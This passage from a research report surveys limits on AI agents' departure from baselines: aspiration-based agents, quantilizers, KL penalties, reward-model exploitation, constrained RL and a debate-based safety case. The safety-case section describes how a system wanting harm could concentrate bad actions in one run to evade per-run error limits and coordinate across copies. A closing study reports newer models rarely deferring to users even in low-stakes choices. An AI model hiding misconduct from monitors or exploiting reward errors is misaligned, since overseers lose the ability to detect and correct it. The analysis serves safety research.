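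The group considered two simple criteria for preventing extreme actions, using the example of an agent that has to end a week with 14 apples and can pick or eat up to six a day. Under the first, which kept its targets near the middle of what was attainable, the agent picked six apples on each of the first two days, two on the third and then rested. Under the second, which favored small changes each day, it did nothing for four days, then picked two, six and six. Both criteria were applied only one step ahead, and both unexpectedly led to two days of picking the maximum of six apples.

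Heitzig's group also warns against always choosing the action with the best safety score, because that score is another imperfect proxy. They propose that the agent choose at random, with safer-looking actions more likely. For example, if three actions have safety losses of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the designer makes the first ten times as likely as the last, the agent would pick them 71%, 22% and 7% of the time under the proposed rule (own arithmetic).

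If a designer fixes the odds of an agent's actions, a 7% chance of the worst action may be acceptable when a mistake loses a few apples, but the chance is still 7% when every loss is a thousand times larger. If she instead fixes how strongly the agent responds to each unit of loss, the agent becomes more careful as the losses grow.

### Learning to hit a target

The planning algorithm needs a world-model, but the project began with agents that learned by trial and error. In 2023, an intern in Heitzig's group adapted Q-learning, in which an agent learns to estimate the future reward from each action.

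The first version had a setting between 0 and 1, where 0 meant minimising the expected reward at each step and 1 meant maximising it. The setting was a poor guide to how much reward the agent would get overall. When the agent repeatedly chose among slot machines, its average reward rose in proportion to the setting, but in a boat-racing game the relationship was curved. In one small example, a setting of one half gave the agent only a quarter of the maximum reward.

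The next version received a target for its total reward. One way to update such a target is to subtract each reward as it arrives, but this can fail. For example, an agent with a target of 10 might unexpectedly receive 15 on half of its attempts. It would then need to lose 5, which may be impossible. If it can't, and it receives exactly 10 on the other half, it averages 12.5.

Moving the target to the same relative position in its new range avoids this problem in theory, but subtraction gave more stable results in the experiments. An agent that rescales its target has to predict how much reward every action will bring, while a maximiser only has to identify the best action. Early in training, the agents underestimated these rewards, so they chose the most rewarding actions and overshot their targets. Later they learned to avoid rewards late in each attempt, which lowered their average reward.

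An agent that underestimates what it can achieve behaves like a maximiser. If its target is 10 and it believes it can get at most 8, it will take the most rewarding actions available, even if they bring 20 (own example).

A third version learned the upper and lower limits separately, so people could change its target without retraining it. With ten times as much training, rescaling caught up with subtraction on the slot machines and in the boat race, but it still performed poorly in a simple grid where the agent had to find an exit.

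After these difficulties, Heitzig turned to planning with a known world-model. Dima and colleagues released code for their algorithm and a corrected version of their paper in February 2025. They also reported preliminary experiments suggesting that an agent with one measure can learn its reference policies instead of calculating them. The experiments with learning agents tested whether the agents could hit their targets. Those with several measures tested how quickly the algorithm could find reference policies. Neither set of experiments tested whether an aspiration-based agent does less hidden harm than a maximiser or a quantilizer.

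### Who sets the target

If every payoff and the target grow by the same factor, the agent behaves the same way, because the algorithm depends only on the target's relative position in the attainable range. The algorithm does not adjust the initial target when more is at stake, so the person who sets the task has to resolve the conflict between ambition and caution.

An ambitious target leaves the safety criteria little influence over which plan the agent chooses. Suppose a safe plan yields 150 and an extreme plan yields 200 but does 100 units of hidden harm. The safe plan yields 50 less, so to average E, the agent can choose it with probability (200 − E)/50. The table shows the result when these are the only plans (own arithmetic).

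| Target | Chance of the safe plan | Expected hidden harm |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 100% | 0 |
| 175 | 50% | 50 |
| 190 | 20% | 80 |
| 199 | 2% | 98 |
| 200 | 0% | 100 |

If people choose the extreme plan 1% of the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would choose it 10% of the time and average 155. An aspiration-based agent with a target of 190 has to choose the plan 80% of the time, no matter how strongly its safety criteria count against it. The quantilizer gives up some gain to limit its departure from the baseline, while the aspiration-based agent departs as far as its target requires.

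Heitzig and colleagues mention that a designer can help the agent avoid extreme actions by calculating its attainable range from more moderate reference policies instead of a maximiser and a minimiser. But this also rules out some targets the agent could otherwise meet, so the designer still has to decide how much ambition to give up.

High stakes also make a guarantee about averages less useful. The household can tolerate a bad shopping trip because surpluses and shortages even out over many weeks, but a bad result from a single, irreversible decision cannot be offset later. The group proposes adding limits on the spread of results and on the worst few per cent of cases. In one deliberately extreme version, the robot must also ensure at most a 5% chance that fewer than eight billion people survive its shopping trip. Such limits can rule out the gamble between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse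 effect, provided the agent's model predicts unlikely events accurately.

Readers of Heitzig's *My lab's small AI safety agenda* (updated 2024) objected that an agent with a limited goal might still do anything to make success more certain. Heitzig replied that in his algorithms, people also specify a desired probability of success, which must be sufficiently below 100%. The agent then has no reason to eliminate all remaining uncertainty.

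This reply works best when failure is tolerable. If an agent could cure 99% of patients but its permitted range is 90% to 95%, it has to let at least 4% of patients die whom it could have cured (own arithmetic). Removing the upper limit avoids those deaths, but the target then permits maximising again, although the agent's safety criteria may still steer it away from that.

Another reader argued that any behaviour can be described as maximising some function. Heitzig agreed, but said the danger comes from an agent, or the process that trains it, actually searching for the maximum. A function that someone constructs afterwards to fit the agent's behaviour plays no part in its choices.

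A third objection was that the real problem is a capable agent with the wrong goal, whether or not it maximises. An agent that turned 10% of the world into paperclips would still be a disaster. Heitzig answered that people might survive this but could not survive if the agent converted everything. He considers avoiding maximisation necessary for safety but not sufficient, and thinks that no agent, human or artificial, should be able to acquire too much power.

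In other discussions, he said that an AI system should refuse a task such as making a trillion paperclips, because it would probably conflict with other people's goals. For the most powerful systems, he suggested that a group of people might have to approve each plan, which would let someone other than the person who set the target reject it.

The target might also come from another machine. Heitzig, Oliver and colleagues (2024), in *Outlook*, sketch a system that divides a complex task into subtasks, each with its own aspiration. Dima and colleagues note that aspirations can arise this way even if the overall goal is to maximise something. A maximiser at the top would then have a reason to give its subordinates targets close to the highest they can reach, where their safety criteria have almost no influence.

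## Limits on departure in trained models, 2022 to 2026

Developers of language models rarely have the complete world-model that Heitzig's planning agents need. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they begin with a reference model, which has learned to imitate human writing, and ask people to compare some of its answers. A reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer. The developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model's score is the proxy, and the reference model supplies the baseline.

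### Two kinds of limit

Developers usually limit departure during training by charging the model for it. The charge depends on the KL divergence between the trained model P and the reference model Q, which adds up a term for every possible answer x:

KL = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

It is zero when the two models behave identically. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. As Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, explain, training then looks for the model with the highest value of

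average reward − β × KL

where β sets the price of departure. The best solution multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Because of the exponential, a fixed β limits departure much less as rewards grow. Suppose the reference model gives an answer once in a million times, and the reward model scores that answer 5 points above all the others, which tie. With β = 1, the trained model gives it about once in 6,700 times. If every score is four times as large and β stays at 1, the trained model gives it 99.8% of the time (own arithmetic). The penalty is like the fixed search cost in the reservation rule, which also matters less as payoffs grow. Kwa and colleagues note that developers often adjust β during training to keep the KL near a target. In that case, multiplying all the scores by the same factor has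 no effect.

The other common limit, best-of-n sampling, needs no further training of the language model. The system draws n answers from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward. An answer must be drawn to be returned, and the chance of drawing it at least once is at most n times its probability under the reference model. Best-of-n therefore makes no answer more than n times as likely, which is the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 1/n.

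The next table compares these methods when scores in the baseline are equally likely anywhere from 0 to 100 (own arithmetic).

| Method | Average score | KL (nats) | Largest increase in any answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 95 | 2.3 | 10 times |
| Best of 10 | 91 | 1.4 | 10 times |
| Best model with a KL of 1.4 | 91 | 1.4 | 11 times |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.25 | 88 | 1.4 | 4 times |

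Among agents that make no answer more than ten times as likely, the quantilizer scores highest, as Taylor's theorem implies. Among agents with a KL of 1.4, it scores lowest but has by far the tightest cap on how much more likely any answer becomes. A designer therefore has to decide whether to limit the average departure or the largest one. The choice hardly matters in this example, because a KL of 1.4 happens to keep every answer within 11 times its usual frequency.

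### Pursuing a learned reward too far

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied what happens as a language model is optimised harder for a learned reward. They could not measure true quality directly, so they used a "gold standard" reward in its place and trained reward models to imitate it. As Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues summarise the result in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the gold-standard score first rose and then fell as optimisation continued. The decline was less steep with larger reward models and with more training data. An agent with a better proxy can therefore aim higher, but in these experiments the gold-standard score still eventually fell.

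Karwowski and colleagues tested whether optimising a proxy reward more strongly eventually lowers the true reward, using small simulated worlds such as grids, cliffs and branching trees. For each world, they drew a true reward at random and built ten proxies that differed from it by increasing amounts. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. That figure depends on how they chose the worlds and proxies, so it is not an estimate of how often the problem occurs in real systems.

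The paper explains Goodhart's law geometrically. It represents every possible way of behaving as a point in a solid with flat faces, and training as a path through the solid in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the proxy and the true reward point in roughly similar directions, both rise at first. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward. Stronger optimisation takes the path past more faces and makes the later turns sharper. Goodhart's law can therefore apply even when every reward is modest and the proxy contains no extreme errors. The paper proposes a rule for stopping training early that provably avoids the decline in true reward.

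### A rare disaster under an average limit

Stopping at a low KL does not guarantee that every individual answer stays close to its usual frequency. Suppose the reference model takes a disastrous action once in a million times, and training raises its probability to 1%. The KL is

0.01 × log(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 × log(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.08 nats

This departure is small by the average measure, KL, but it makes the disaster 10,000 times as likely. A quantilizer with the same KL has q = 0.92 and makes no action more than 1.09 times as likely. Best-of-n sampling would need n of at least 10,000 to raise a probability that much, which corresponds to a KL of at least about 8.2 nats (own arithmetic).

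The KL measure can stay small even when a disaster becomes much more likely, because it weights each action by its new probability and counts only the logarithm of the increase. Making disasters rarer in the baseline therefore helps much less than a designer might expect. The table shows the highest probability of disaster that several limits allow, as calculated for this report.

| Limit | Baseline frequency one in a million | Baseline frequency one in a trillion |
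|---|---|---|
| KL of 0.08 | 1% | 0.4% |
| KL of 1 | 9.5% | 4.3% |
| KL of 10 | 76% | 39% |
| Probability-ratio cap of 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 billion |

If a disaster is a million times rarer in the baseline, its highest permitted probability falls by a factor of a million under the cap, but only by about half under the KL limits.

These are worst cases, because training moves probability onto the disaster only if the reward model scores it highly enough to outweigh the KL penalty. With β = 1 and all other answers tied, a disaster with an initial probability of one in a million must score about 9.2 points above the other answers to reach 1%, and 13.8 points above them to reach 50% (own arithmetic). The danger depends on how large the reward model's errors can be.

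### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues write the proxy score as the true value plus an error and ask how often very large errors occur. A quantity has a heavy tail if the chance of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. They prove that if the proxy score has a heavy tail in the baseline, then for any average proxy score and any limit above zero on KL divergence from the baseline, some policy reaches that score within that limit.

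The proof assigns a probability proportional to 1/t to an error of size t, so the average rises by about the same amount however large t is. Suppose the baseline probability of an error larger than t is 1/t². An agent can then raise its average score by at least 10 in any of the following ways (own arithmetic).

| Size of error | Baseline frequency | Frequency after training | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
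| Over 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.08 |
| Over 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0013 |
| Over 10 million | 1 in 100 trillion | 1 in a million | 0.00002 |

The more extreme the error, the less the agent has to depart from the baseline to benefit from it. If large errors were exponentially rare, with an error above t having probability e⁻ᵗ, the change in the first row would require a departure of about 9.9 nats instead of 0.08.

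Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for cases where the proxy score grows without limit while the true value ends up no better than the reference model's. The term does not imply a disaster, although an answer with an enormous error may also do hidden harm. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the reward and the KL of an agent with a fixed β would grow.

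Holding the KL divergence at a fixed level is a greater concern. An agent may be able to raise its score by improving its ordinary answers, exploiting scoring errors more often, or looking for larger errors. Once its score is high, it can gain more by exploiting larger errors than by improving its answers, and it has little KL left for improving quality.

Quantilizers and satisficers also have this problem. Kwa and colleagues also prove that, when the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavy tail, raising the threshold for accepting an option eventually returns the average true value of accepted options to the baseline average. In an invented example (own arithmetic), 10% of options have a true value of 10 and the rest have a true value of 0, so the baseline average is 1. For t of at least 1, the light-tailed error exceeds t with probability e⁻ᵗ and the heavy-tailed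 error with probability 1/t².

| Bar | Average true value, light tail | Average true value, heavy tail | Most that hidden harm can grow, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | no growth |
| 11 | 10 | 9.3 | 9 times |
| 20 | 10 | 3.1 | 310 times |
| 100 | 10 | 1.2 | 9,800 times |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.0 | 1 million times |

With the heavy tail, an agent that raises its bar from 11 to 1,000 loses nearly all of its true gain and accepts a far weaker limit on hidden harm. In the search models, an agent should raise its bar when more is at stake, but doing so would lead this agent to select for error.

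A high correlation between proxy and goal does not rule this out. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further selection by the proxy stops helping, from a strong form, in which it does harm. If the goal is bounded and large errors follow a power law, as in the heavy-tailed column, the strong form applies. With a correlation of ρ across the baseline, selecting less than a fraction

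√(1/ρ² − 1)

of the options can then be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.9, an agent should be no more selective than taking roughly the top half. At 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and taking the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

If the goal and the errors both follow bell curves, the proxy stays useful under much stronger selection. At a correlation of 0.99, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough condition for that case would allow selection down to about one option in 50 billion (calculated here from their formula). A designer who measures only the correlation therefore cannot tell whether q should be 0.14 or almost zero. She also needs to know about the largest errors, which are the hardest to observe in a test.

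Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized, to score 30,000 random strings and 16,000 strings written by a language model. Most results were consistent with light tails, though one test was ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. Giving the highest-scoring one they found a probability of 1% would have increased the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and the average reward by only about 0.02. The KL penalty worked well against that string because the language model was so unlikely to write it.

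This is reassuring about those two models, but a light-tailed score does not prove that the errors are light-tailed. The search also covered only a tiny part of all possible text. Agents that earn rewards for results in the world may face different errors. Financial returns, for example, have heavy tails. A designer could cap a trading agent's reward to remove the extreme values, but Kwa and colleagues point out that the agent would have no reason to consider huge gains or losses.

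### When the baseline is a model

Taylor's guarantee assumes known baseline frequencies, but a language model's reference distribution is only a learned imitation of people. A KL penalty keeps the trained model close to that imitation, including its mistakes.

Suppose that in an unfamiliar situation careful people would take a harmful action once in a million times, but the reference model has seen few similar cases and takes it 1% of the time. A trained model that takes it 10% of the time is only 0.14 nats from the reference model and stays within a probability-ratio cap of 10. But it is about 1.06 nats from careful people's behavior and 100,000 times as likely as they are to take the harmful action (own arithmetic).

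Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell argued in 2024 that keeping an agent close to a learned imitator may fail to restrain it in new situations. Cohen and Hutter's earlier pessimistic agent could defer to its mentor in such situations. A KL penalty does not include a way to defer, so a developer would have to add one.

A related gap arises because the training penalty weights each situation by how often the model meets it. If one situation in 10,000 is an emergency, a departure of 10 nats there adds only 0.001 nats to the average (own arithmetic). A penalty that looks strict overall can therefore leave the model almost unrestrained in the rare cases where the stakes are highest.

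### Tightening a limit on measured harm

A designer who can measure harm can limit it directly instead of limiting departure. In constrained reinforcement learning, an agent seeks the highest reward among policies that meet a safety threshold. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025) considers an agent that does not know the threshold in advance, like a self-driving car in a country with unfamiliar traffic rules.

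The agent estimates the threshold from noisy observations and puts a margin of error around the estimate. A strict version adds the margin to the estimate, so it requires more safety than is probably necessary, and a loose version subtracts it. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes four times as many observations. A designer can choose a setting between the two, although the theorems cover only the strict and loose versions.

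Zuo and He prove that the total reward lost and the total violation of the threshold both grow no faster than roughly the square root of the number of attempts. They conclude that the strict version leads to fewer violations but loses more reward than the loose version. Since the theorems give only upper bounds, this comparison need not be true of every task.

The measure of violation also suits some high-stakes tasks better than others. If the total violation were exactly the square root of the number of attempts, it would be 100 after 10,000 attempts, or 0.01 per attempt. That may be acceptable for exceeding a pollution limit but not for crashing a car. Zuo and He also add up results above and below the threshold, so an unusually safe attempt can cancel out a dangerous one.

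*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) tested how a stricter safety limit affects the reward a simulated robot earns. The researchers built eight tasks, such as walking under a low ceiling or pushing a block past hazards. A robot incurs a cost when it breaks a safety rule, for example by touching a hazard. The researchers trained robots with one constrained method, PPOLag, using cost budgets of 15, 25 and 35 per attempt. PPOLag raises the penalty on costs when they exceed the budget and lowers it when they fall below. It adapted to all three budgets, but tightening the budget from 25 to 15 reduced reward by much more than loosening it from 25 to 35 increased it.

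A quantilizer behaves similarly. In the earlier example with S = 200 and k = 1, harm ceilings of 15, 25 and 35 permit average gains of 193.3, 196.0 and 197.1. Lowering the ceiling from 25 to 15 therefore reduces the average gain by 2.7, while raising it from 25 to 35 adds only 1.1 (own arithmetic). In both cases, the agent makes the most valuable departures first, so the last units of permitted harm add the least reward.

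The test can also represent a rise in the stakes, because reducing the budget from 25 to 15 restricts the robot as much as keeping it at 25 while every cost grows by two-thirds. If a designer holds the ceiling on harm constant as the stakes rise, each rise is therefore likely to reduce performance by more than the last.

Some methods stayed within the budget much more often than others. With the standard budget of 25, PPOLag kept its average cost within the limit in 96% of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty, but it had the best safe reward in only two. P3O had the best safe reward in eight but stayed within the limit in only 71%. Results at the end of training also did not show earlier violations. In a task that required a humanoid robot to respect a speed limit, P3O exceeded its budget by more than 100% on average during training but finished within it.

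Such violations do no real damage in simulation. CRAX also gives every robot a direct signal of the harm it does, so these tests show how agents trade reward against measured harm, but not how they handle hidden harm. Tomilin and colleagues varied the budget for only one method and did not test language models.

### One bad action or many

An average budget is most useful when no single mistake is decisive. Buhl and colleagues make this a condition of their safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Two copies of an AI system debate whether an answer or a proposed step is correct, and training rewards them according to a simulated human judge's verdict. If the method works, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction ε of cases. Developers keep training the system during use to keep that fraction small.

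The remaining mistakes are tolerable only if a few of them can't do serious harm. Sabotaging a research project, for instance, might require a series of false results that all pass inspection. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare the number of bad actions needed to cause serious harm with the number the system is likely to take before developers reset it.

Whether an error rate is safe depends on how many bad actions it takes to cause harm. If a system takes 1,000 actions per run and 0.1% of them are bad, it averages one bad action per run. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of harm in a run is about one in nine million when harm takes at least ten bad actions, but 63% when it takes only one (own arithmetic).

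A system that wanted to do harm would spread its mistakes unevenly. It could behave perfectly in nine runs and take ten bad actions in the tenth, and still average one bad action per run (own arithmetic). Buhl and colleagues guard against this by assuming that every error is as harmful as possible and requiring an error rate that holds within each run. They also reset the datacentre to stop the system coordinating across runs, though they acknowledge that copies of the same system might find other ways to do so.

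Buhl and colleagues' argument fails when a single action can cause serious harm, because the permitted error rate is no longer safe and developers cannot wait for a mistake and then retrain. For these cases, they suggest debating candidate actions before the system carries any out, and generating many candidates to reduce the risk further. They expect this to solve only part of the problem, and they do not consider even their argument for low-stakes settings strong with current techniques.

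The choice of limit also matters more when one action is enough to cause a disaster. Suppose the disaster has a baseline frequency of one in a million per decision, and an agent makes 1,000 decisions. The chance of at least one disaster is at most about 1% if each decision has a probability-ratio cap of 10, but it can be 99.996% if each has a KL limit of 0.08 instead (own arithmetic).

Buhl and colleagues deal with high stakes mainly by changing the setting. They keep the research agent in its offline datacentre, limit each run to a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and check the resulting paper in repeated debates. The agent can remain ambitious about its research because each mistake has less effect on the outside world. This approach can satisfy both demands in a way that the search and ruin models do not include, but only if the work can be done in isolation.

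### Whether models respond to stakes

Designers set all these limits, but a model might also have learned to behave differently when more depends on its answer. Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*. They tested 27 language models from six families on ten scenarios in which two values conflict, such as safety and honesty, and made each model choose between two responses. They used 21 wordings of every scenario and counted a choice only if the model made it again when they reversed the order of the responses.

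One of the values is autonomy, which in this study means respecting the user's own decision, not how independently the model acts. In one scenario, a user with little savings has had a bad day and asks for a letter resigning immediately. The autonomy response is to write the letter, and the alternative is to go through the user's finances and options first.

Of the four scenarios that involve autonomy, Mitic and colleagues class two as high-stakes: a request about drones that could have dangerous uses and a patient's decision to give up chemotherapy. They class the other two, the resignation letter and a satirical sketch, as low-stakes. The table shows how often the oldest and newest models they tested in each family chose autonomy.

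| Family | Oldest, high stakes | Oldest, low stakes | Newest, high stakes | Newest, low stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10% | 33% | 14% | 28% |
| GPT | 17% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini | 35% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama | 2% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok | 0% | 31% | 41% | 33% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 67% | 5% | 3% |

The 1,649 Americans who answered the same questions chose autonomy 54% of the time when the stakes were low and 46% when they were high. For the oldest models, the average gap was wider, at about 22 percentage points. For the newest, it was about one point (own arithmetic), because most had stopped deferring to users even in the low-stakes scenarios. If deferring less counts as caution, the newest models became more cautious in the scenarios where caution mattered least, but not more sensitive to stakes.

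This is weak evidence about the effect of stakes alone. Each level of stakes has only two scenarios, which also differ in other ways. For example, the drone request sets autonomy against safety, while the sketch sets autonomy against equity. Each percentage is based on at most 42 usable answers, most of them to rewordings of the same two questions. The newest models tested include GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and later models may behave differently.

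A more direct test would change only the size of the possible loss in a scenario, as Holt and Laury did with payoffs. A choice between two fixed responses can show whether a model defers to the user, but to show whether the model raises its aspiration level, the test would also need to let it keep looking for a better answer.
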